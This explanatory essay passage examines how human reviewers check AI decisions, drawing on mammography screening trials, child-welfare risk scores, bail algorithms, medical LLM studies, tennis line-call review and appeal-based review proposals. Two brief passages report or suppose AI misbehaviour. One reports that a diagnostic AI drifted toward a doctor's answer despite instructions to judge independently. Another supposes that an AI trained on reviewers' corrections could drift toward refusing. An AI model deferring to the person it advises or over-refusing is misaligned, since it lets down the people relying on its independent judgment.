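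If the Board had assigned the same attorneys to the riskiest drafts, they would have read more bad decisions and probably passed most of them. The Board should therefore change the standard its reviewers apply before it changes how it selects drafts. It could test this with little extra work by randomly assigning half of its sampled drafts to attorneys who apply the Veterans Court's standard, then comparing how often the court sends back decisions from each half.

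## Mammogram screening with one reader, two readers or none

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) in Sweden compared tiered review with equal review by assigning screening mammograms to one or the other at random. The studies of veterans' and disability decisions did not use random assignment. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every woman's images, although more than 99% of the women don't have cancer. Half the women in the trial got double reading. For the other half, an AI system scored the images, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read them.

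The AI only sorted the images, and radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests. A Spanish trial, AITIC, later tested a plan for the AI to clear most women without anyone looking at their images.

### How the score divided the work

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure and give early results for the first 80,033 women. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first's conclusion. The program failed to produce a score for 0.8% of the women, and two radiologists read their images as usual.

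The same 16 radiologists read for both halves of the trial, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which half to work on. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of them.

| AI score | Examinations | Radiologists reading each | Cancers found | Readings per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 210 |
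| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 28 |

If radiologists read 50 examinations an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, finding one cancer took about 100 hours of reading among examinations with the lowest scores and about half an hour among those with the highest. The top tier held 7% of the examinations and 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. The extra readers and attention in that tier could explain some of this, but probably not much, because in earlier studies that applied the same version of the program to old images, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10.

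The program was much worse at recognizing the cancers that radiologists had missed. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, only about 45% of the cancers that were found between screenings had received a score of 10. The other 55% would have gone to a single reader under the Swedish rule.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

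MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grew after the mammogram, so not all of them result from mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier images.

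The veterans' board could raise its accuracy rate by counting fewer things as errors, but radiologists can't lower the interval cancer rate that way, because the cancer appears whatever the readers thought of the image.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomized 105,934 women, and the analysis left out 19 of them. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the counts of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and the reading totals from ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half*.

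| | AI-supported, one or two readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

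MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, or about 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women at the control group's rate. The trial's designers chose it by considering both interval cancers and radiologists' workload, in effect deciding how much extra risk the reduction in reading could justify.

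The AI-supported method would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates lay below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI-supported group would have pushed the upper limit above 1.2.

The trial doesn't establish a fall in interval cancers, because the same confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). If the true fall were 12%, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance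 of detecting it. England has just launched a trial of AI-aided screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women in total, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Much of the coverage still presented the fall as a finding. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement. Lund University, which ran the trial, emphasized that the AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes. The counts were 43 and 59, and chance would split 102 cases at least that unevenly about one time in seven.

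The rise in sensitivity is better supported (p = 0.031), but it doesn't mean that radiologists missed correspondingly fewer dangerous cancers. The percentages imply that screening found about 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if both groups had had the same number of interval cancers as the control group did, the AI group's sensitivity would have been about 78%.

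Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the other 65 need an explanation. Some of the excess may be luck. The next screening round would probably have found many of these tumours, in which case finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm. Treating those women would have been a mistake, but following individual patients won't reveal it. ScienceBlog reports that screening detected more early, non-invasive cancers and more of a slow-growing invasive type in the AI group, with no matching fall in either between screenings. The next screening round should help distinguish between these explanations.

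The trial is still useful because it showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings without interval cancers increasing by more than 20%. It took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, who knew which group they were reading for. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could rely on the AI too much over time.

### What happened to the cancers nobody would have read

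In the Swedish scheme, the single reading of scores 1–7 took up most of the radiologists' time and found 6 of the 244 cancers. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy without that reading. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the strategy used the same version of Transpara and treated scores of 1–7 as normal, with no human reading. Two radiologists, with the AI's support, read every exam that scored 8–10.

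In AITIC's paired design, the researchers applied both strategies to all 31,301 women, so every woman also had standard double reading without AI. This removes the chance differences between groups that make the Swedish results hard to interpret. It also means that radiologists read the images that the AI strategy would have left unread, so nobody's care depended on the AI alone.

| | AI strategy | Standard double reading |
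|---|---|---|
| Examinations left unread | 19,917 | 0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 22,768 | 62,602 |
| Cancers found | 228 | 198 |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.8% |

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the trial's own report, states that workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose by 15.2% with the AI strategy. Recalls also rose, by 14.8% (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). The whole interval is above the 5% non-inferiority margin, so the data show that the AI strategy increased recalls by more than the researchers had allowed.

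The AI strategy led to about 220 more recalls and found 30 more cancers. About 13% of recalled women had cancer under either strategy, so the additional recalls found cancer about as often as the ordinary ones. A program that was satisfied with its old balance between missed cancers and false alarms might accept the additional recalls, depending on how much harm false alarms do. It would still need staff to examine those women, and some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The AI strategy found 35% more non-invasive cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

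The pairing also shows which cancers each strategy missed. Of the 252 cancers that the two strategies found between them, standard reading missed 54 and the AI strategy missed 24. Of those 24, 11 were in the group that the AI had cleared. In the other 13 cases, the AI strategy sent the images to radiologists but still did not detect the cancer.

Leaving the 19,917 low-scoring examinations unread would therefore have missed 11 cancers, or about one in every 1,800 examinations. Those 11 were 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. To find them, radiologists did 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, adds that for 10 of the 11 (91%), only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything. A single human reader would probably have missed some of them too.

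The unread group contained at least 11 cancers and probably more, because standard double reading also misses some. The paired design doesn't allow a comparison of interval cancers either, because doctors investigated and treated what they found after a recall under either strategy. Nobody can tell which of the 11 would have become dangerous before the next screening.

Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women screened by tomosynthesis, which builds a partly three-dimensional image from several X-rays, although fewer than half the women had this kind of examination. Overall detection by tomosynthesis stayed about the same under the AI strategy, so the radiologists must have made up for most of these losses by finding more cancers among the higher scores. A program director who looked only at the total would not see that more cancers were being missed in one tier.

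The results also don't cover every woman who attends screening. AITIC excluded women with symptoms, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*. In the early Swedish results, radiologists recalled 114 women with scores of 1–9 because of something the women had reported, such as a lump. Someone would still have to read those reports if low-scoring mammograms went unread. ScreenPoint Medical states that regulators have cleared Transpara only as an aid to radiologists, which doesn't include leaving images unread.

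### How much of the gain came from the tiers

It would be a mistake to credit tiered reading with everything that improved in the Swedish trial. For examinations scoring 8–10, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists looked at each image without the marks and then again with them. They could see the risk score of every examination, including the low ones. And they had instructions to recall the roughly 1% of women with the highest scores unless the image was an obvious false alarm. (They recalled 189 of these 490 women, and 136 had cancer.)

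Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores, expecting high scores to make them more willing to recall a woman and low scores to make them less willing. The tiers therefore changed the standard of review as well as the number of reviewers.

Removing readers can't explain why radiologists found more cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an older analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, removing the second reader from the 36,815 examinations that scored 1–9 would have missed about 16 cancers if the second reader's additional finds were spread evenly over all examinations, or about 3 if they were distributed across the scores like the other cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 41 more cancers than those in the control group at that stage. The tiers saved work, and some combination of the marks, the scores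 and the instruction probably helped radiologists find enough additional cancers to more than offset any missed through single reading.

AITIC allows a rougher but more direct separation. The AI strategy missed 11 cancers because low-scoring examinations went unread. Among the examinations that radiologists did read, it found 54 cancers that the other round of reading missed, and missed 13 that the other round found, a net gain of 41. Two rounds of reading always disagree about some cancers, but without help from the AI the disagreements should have been about equal in both directions. The additional recalls probably account for part of the gain too, since radiologists who recall more women usually find more cancers.

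Other trials support this, though not consistently. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that using AI to sort examinations left detection almost unchanged (a ratio of 1.02), partly because researchers had set their thresholds to keep it stable. Showing AI marks to a single reader raised detection by 31%, but this estimate came from two American studies, and its interval ran from a 10% fall to a 91% rise. A more recent American study of Transpara as an aid for single readers found no significant benefit, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study*. That study used tomosynthesis, for which AITIC also found no gain in detection.

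A trial could settle the question by adding a group in which two radiologists read every examination with the same scores and marks. If that group did no better than the tiered one, the second reading of low-scoring examinations would add almost nothing. Lång and colleagues are doing a less complete but much cheaper analysis. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that they are running the AI on the control group's images to compare how radiologists with and without its help performed on high- and low-scoring examinations. This could show where the gain occurred, but it couldn't separate the effect of the marks from that of knowing the score.

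Replacing one of the two readers with an AI for every examination saves about as much work as using tiers, and it can also preserve detection. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, tested this approach. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists, with an interval from no change to 9%. The review advises against averaging this result with MASAI's because the trials addressed different questions.

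### Checking everyone twice is an unusual alternative

The control group in MASAI got two readings for everyone, but most overseers of AI can check only a sample. To compare the tiered plan with uniform spot-checking, a trial would give every woman one reader and send a random 7% to a second, which would take about as many readings as the tiered plan. In the early results, a random 2,875 examinations would have included about 18 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found, while the 2,875 with the highest scores included 208. Many of those 208 would have been obvious to the first reader, so choosing examinations by score would add less than the gap between 18 and 208. Still, the tiered plan did no worse than a second reading of everything, which is a harder standard to meet than a second reading of 7%. It did so with the help of the AI's marks, which a random plan could also use.

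Later follow-up can also show which women developed cancer even if no one read their images, an advantage few other uses of AI have. A program that adopted the Spanish strategy would stop the standard readings and lose the evidence they provide about the unread group. A random floor would be a weak replacement. If readers checked 5% of the 19,917 low-score examinations, or about 1,000, they would most likely find no cancers, since the rate is one in 1,800. A cancer registry would provide better evidence because it records interval cancers among all 19,917 women.

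The registry is slow, however. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then a newer version of Transpara gave 93.5% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Lång and colleagues kept the images to test later versions against the known outcomes.

An agency that uses AI to refuse benefits could keep its files for the same purpose, but it often wouldn't learn which refusals were wrong. A patient whose cancer was missed usually returns to a doctor, but someone wrongly refused a benefit may give up, and the agency's records will look the same as if the refusal had been correct.

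## Which errors reviewers catch: child-welfare scores and tennis line calls

Finding out which errors reviewers catch requires knowing which decisions were wrong. A software fault made that possible at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has used county records to give screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool flags the report, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

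For a time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so it could score a family with a long record as if the family had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports in which the screener had a real choice. Most of the scores shown were right or nearly right.

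Screeners investigated 66% of the flagged reports, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When a report should have been flagged, they were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score appeared, even if the score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made much less difference, except in the top bracket.

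The screeners took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after it arrived, but among reports that deserved a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. The investigations also suggest that they were right to distrust the low scores. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case in more than half of those whose true score was higher, compared with 15% of the rest.

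Screeners had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. They had also learned the job without a score. They may never have noticed a fault in the tool, since following their own information would have produced the same pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers can catch data faults when they have the original records. It is much weaker evidence about scores that the tool calculates correctly but that predict badly.

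The fault also didn't affect reports at random. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment at a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models to score applicants from 1 to 10. The models disagreed about 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 admissions cycle, and the admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

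Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1), which was not statistically significant. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an effect at the top of that interval could still have improved their chances by about a quarter. Admissions officers apparently didn't rely heavily on the score, but the experiment can't show whether they corrected errors, because there is no agreed right answer on whom to admit.

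### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had similar freedom and mostly used it badly. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations for low-risk defendants and 54% of its detention recommendations for high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

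A judge might override the algorithm only to release more people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 20% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have lowered that rate to 17%, the judge's choice of whom to release raised it by 3 percentage points.

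Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from what defendants did when more lenient judges released them.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Ninety percent did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. The two groups overrode about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a judge's override rate is almost no indication of whether the overrides are good.

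The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain other defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that the sample had only 62 judges, so these explanations are tentative.

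Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe research on a different bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, whose recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges working alone did. In the first randomized field trial of such a tool, showing judges its assessments did not significantly change their error rates.

Laboratory experiments also suggest that the result depends on whether the person or the AI performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

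One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. People scored 81% alone at identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the ones from 2022–23 showed no overall effect. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update covering only generative AI, found the old pattern again. It drew on 420 papers and found that AI improved human performance by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the human alone and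 the AI alone.

AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, with only small human checks. The update covers only peer-reviewed work, so it probably misses the newest models. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which fits the idea of having people review only the questions they judge well. But that result is exploratory, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

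### Doctors and newer models

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The following breakdown, calculated from the published counts, shows how well they filtered the AI's answers.

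| AI's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors' answers were less accurate than the AI's. If we treat the doctors as reviewers, they fixed 31 of its 92 errors (d = 34%) and replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones (f = 10%). At this AI error rate, d has to be more than 7 times f for review to improve accuracy, and here it was about 3 times. The AI used Llama 4 Scout, which is well behind the best current models, and with a more accurate model d would have to be an even larger multiple of f.

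The average also hides a large difference between kinds of error. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer, doctors who saw no support for the AI's answer in the cited sources kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while doctors who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a doctor already inclined to accept an answer might read its sources generously.

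Omissions are harder to catch, because reviewers have nothing on the page to check. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In a randomized study from the same project, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with access to GPT-5.4 but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good advice that the model had given them. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's own advice.

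A smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), is more encouraging. Nine primary-care doctors adopted AI suggestions selectively and made very few harmful changes. One doctor rejected advice to start a thyroid drug before a confirming test. The AI's error was visible in the advice itself, unlike an omission.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

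Tan and colleagues' advice to collect the reviewer's judgment before showing the AI's reasoning has some experimental support. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 laypeople in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty from witness statements. A supposed AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the statements in one of the three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards.

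The order had the opposite effect in the two cases where the AI was right. Of those who judged first, 35% got both right, compared with 63% of those who saw the AI's answers first. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, again found that seeing a wrong answer first distorted people's judgments.

People who judged independently first were still swayed by the AI's wrong answer. Once they saw it and could confirm or change it, their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34% at the same step. So an agency should record the reviewer's first answer and send disagreements with the AI to someone else. If it keeps only the final answer, it may lose most of the benefit of having reviewers judge first.

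The order mattered less among doctors. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Those who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI alone scored highest, though not significantly, and seeing a mostly correct answer early does little harm.

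The AI also seemed to drift towards the doctor's answer, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyze each case independently before considering that answer. An agency that uses a second AI to check its reviewers should therefore hide their answers from it.

### When a machine reviews people

In professional tennis, a machine reviews human decisions. Since 2006, players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a line call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye can overturn it in front of the crowd. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues studied how officials' calls changed in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2026). Hawk-Eye was already recording where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so they could measure accuracy the same way in 109 matches without review and 589 with it, including on calls that nobody challenged.

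Under review, officials wrongly called more balls "in" when they landed up to 20 mm outside the line, with the error rate rising by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. The rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls landing up to 20 mm inside the line. The table covers all balls within 100 mm of the line and gives raw counts, unadjusted for differences between matches.

| Mistakes per 100 calls | Wrong "in" | Wrong "out" | Total |
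|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' calls without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Officials' calls with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Corrected after a challenge | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Left standing with review | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

After adjustment, the officials' total mistakes fell by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Knowing that Hawk-Eye would catch their errors doesn't seem to have made the officials careless. But on the closest serves, within 20 mm of the line, mistakes rose by 7.3 points.

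The shift probably happened because wrong "out" calls cause more trouble. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the ball was out and the point is settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that decision. Within matches, officials called more close balls in after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call and fewer after it overturned an "in" call, and the first effect was stronger.

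Tournaments adopted review at different times and not at random, so something else could have contributed to the shift. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also cite two studies that found baseball umpires also adjusted their calls under the challenge system Major League Baseball introduced in 2026.

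The shift in officials' calls made review about 32% more valuable, assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and that corrections have no drawbacks. But after corrections, it left about 0.4 more wrong "in" calls and 1.6 fewer wrong "out" calls per 100. The shift would therefore have made review less valuable if a wrong "in" call were more than about four times as harmful as a wrong "out" call.

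An AI system trained on its reviewers' corrections could shift in a similar way. If reviewers usually catch wrong approvals but rarely catch wrong refusals, the training data would push the system towards refusing.

Human reviewers also respond to how an error would affect them personally. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a recommendation for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

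### What to measure before allowing overrides

When a decision has only two outcomes, overriding it wrongly creates the opposite kind of error. A screener who wrongly dismisses a flagged report leaves a child at risk, and one who wrongly acts on an unflagged report puts a family through a needless investigation. The false-override loss M in one direction is therefore the loss L in the other.

Suppose a needless investigation does harm A, a missed case does harm B, and a share π of the screener's dismissals of flagged reports are right. Leaving aside the cost of review, these dismissals do more good than harm only if

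π·A > (1 − π)·B, or π > B/(A + B).

If missing a case is 10 times as bad as a needless investigation, more than 91% of the dismissals have to be right. For overrides that add an investigation, slightly more than 9% is enough. A screener who is right half the time in both directions should be free to add investigations but not to cancel them. Allegheny County had a mild version of this rule, since screeners needed a supervisor's approval only to dismiss a flagged report. The county's screeners were also better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

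A more accurate AI also lowers the share of overrides that are right. If a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong decisions and wrongly overrides 5% of correct ones, about 57% of the overrides are right when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 20% when it is wrong 2% of the time. Overseers therefore need to measure this share again whenever they change the model.

Overrides that dismiss a report are also harder to check than overrides that add an investigation, because an investigation shows whether it was needed, while a dismissed report usually produces no further evidence. To check the dismissals, the county would have to investigate a random sample of them, much as a random floor requires.

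Overseers should also measure d separately for each important kind of error, such as wrong data, misread rules, omissions, and wrong answers with convincing sources. They need about 100 errors of each kind to estimate d to within 10 percentage points. Chanda and colleagues had only 23 cases in which a doctor who had the right answer saw a wrong answer that seemed well sourced, so the 95% interval for the share who resisted it runs from 17% to 53%.

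If an AI is wrong 2% of the time and its errors divide equally among four kinds, finding 100 of each would require checking about 20,000 randomly chosen decisions. Planting cases with known answers takes less work and can measure f as well as d. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make reviewers look better at catching errors than they are.

The tennis results suggest that overseers should also record the AI's error rates, by type, before review begins and again after its developers have started using the corrections. Otherwise they may credit review with preventing one kind of error and miss an increase in another.

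An office-wide average isn't enough either, because in the bail study it would have hidden the 10% of judges whose overrides helped. An agency could test each reviewer and let them override only in the directions where they pass.

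## Human review only on appeal, and the evidence from insurance denials

If reviewers often make decisions worse by overriding an AI, one response is to keep them out of the first decision. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) proposes this, mainly for medicine. The AI decides every case, and a person reviews a decision only if the patient or someone else affected by it asks. Most decisions therefore get complete deference.

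Having humans review decisions only on appeal saves money, because experts are expensive and most people won't appeal. It also keeps humans out of the first decision, which they can make worse, as most of the bail judges did. An appeal gives patients a say, which may make them trust the system more. It also lets a human reviewer weigh moral questions that the designers would otherwise have to settle in advance.

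The rest of the case for appeals is that patients may know relevant facts that the model doesn't take into account. A program that ranks people for kidney transplants may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for a patient there. Psychologists call such facts broken-leg cues, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the movies but doesn't include the fact that the professor has just broken a leg. Appeals have an advantage here over random checks and risk scores because a patient can raise a fact that nobody entered, which a score can't use to select cases for review. If the same fact keeps coming up, developers can add it to the model.

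Cohen and colleagues also describe an AI that chooses which embryo to implant in fertility treatment. Young patients, or those who can afford another cycle, may accept its choice because they can try again. An older patient with few eggs left may want an embryologist to review it. The example is meant to illustrate trust, but it is also about reversibility. If patients always knew which mistakes they couldn't undo, the clinic could sort cases by harm using their appeals instead of a scoring system.

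### Which appeals get a fresh decision

Cohen and colleagues would set the standard of review by whether the AI or the human reviewer is likely to judge better. An AI may be better than a person at deciding whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, so reviewers would overturn its decision on questions of accuracy only for clear error. Reviewers would decide de novo whether the model itself is misspecified or unfair, looking at the whole model as well as the patient's case.

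Their example of an unfair model is an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their need for care. In the data, Black patients' care cost less at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. A reviewer reading a single file would see only a patient with modest past costs and a modest allocation of care. The bias becomes obvious when someone compares many files.

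For this reason, they suggest grouping similar appeals, as US courts sometimes do, and sending them to a specialized team, as Congress did with patent appeals. The team's rulings could serve as precedents for the AI's developers, so one appeal could correct more than one file. If many hospitals use the same AI, one outside body could hear all their appeals, or each hospital could follow a common template.

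The split is hard to apply because patients usually won't know which kind of error they have suffered. Someone who gets too little help can say that the answer is wrong but can't tell that the developers chose the wrong target. A reviewer who treats the complaint as a dispute about accuracy will defer to the model. The proposal therefore needs grouping, because without it few cases would reach the de novo tier.

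Access to appeals is the least settled part of the design. If there are too many appeals, reviewers could choose which to hear, as the Supreme Court does, or the organization could charge a fee or penalize frivolous appeals. If people with good cases give up, the organization could provide free "appeal assistants", modeled on public defenders, or pay those who win. Cohen and colleagues think the choice depends on how well people can judge their own cases. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing different ways of involving people.

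### Less deference, or deference that has to be earned

In *Rethinking Appellate Review in the Age of AI-Assisted Judicial Decisions*, Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge, considers what should happen if trial judges start using generative AI. Appeals courts would still decide questions of law de novo, but Schlegel sees a strong argument for doing the same with findings of fact and rulings on evidence, which would give trial judges much less deference.

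Appeals courts usually defer on those questions because the trial judge was in the courtroom, but that reason may no longer hold if an AI analyzed the evidence or suggested the damages. Nobody on appeal can see how the AI weighed the evidence or examine its training data for bias, so a deferential court could unknowingly uphold a biased finding. De novo review avoids this problem because judges who work out their own answer don't need to know how the AI reached its own.

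This is a sensible default for an untested AI, since there is no evidence that its findings deserve any weight. Schlegel asks "why would we ever give deference to a bot?" One reason would be tests showing that the bot makes fewer errors than the reviewer.

Schlegel concedes that wider de novo review would add to appeals courts' workload and could slow them down. The extra work could defeat the rule's purpose, because judges told to decide every AI-assisted finding afresh might skim them, much as the two courts that received a surge of immigration cases seem to have reviewed civil appeals less strictly. The rule would also require trial judges to disclose when they had used AI, so someone would have to decide whether that includes using it to summarize an exhibit.

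In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that government agencies earn deference from courts by testing their AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, its data, its measured accuracy for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and every change to it. Independent auditors would check whether the agency had met set standards. Courts would presume that the technical side of the agency's decisions was reasonable if it had, and would be more skeptical if it hadn't. Caputo calls this "deference to audit", in contrast to deference to the agency's expertise.

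A claimant could still win despite the presumption by using evidence from the dossier to show a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. If a change to the model substantially altered its decisions, the agency would have to issue a new notice and update the dossier, because the change might amount to changing the rule.

Caputo prefers audits to explanations because an audit tests what the system does, whatever reasons it gives. An audit can also find errors that no claimant has raised, and correcting the system fixes them in every later case. One audit can support many decisions, so oversight should get cheaper per decision. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the systems' complexity.

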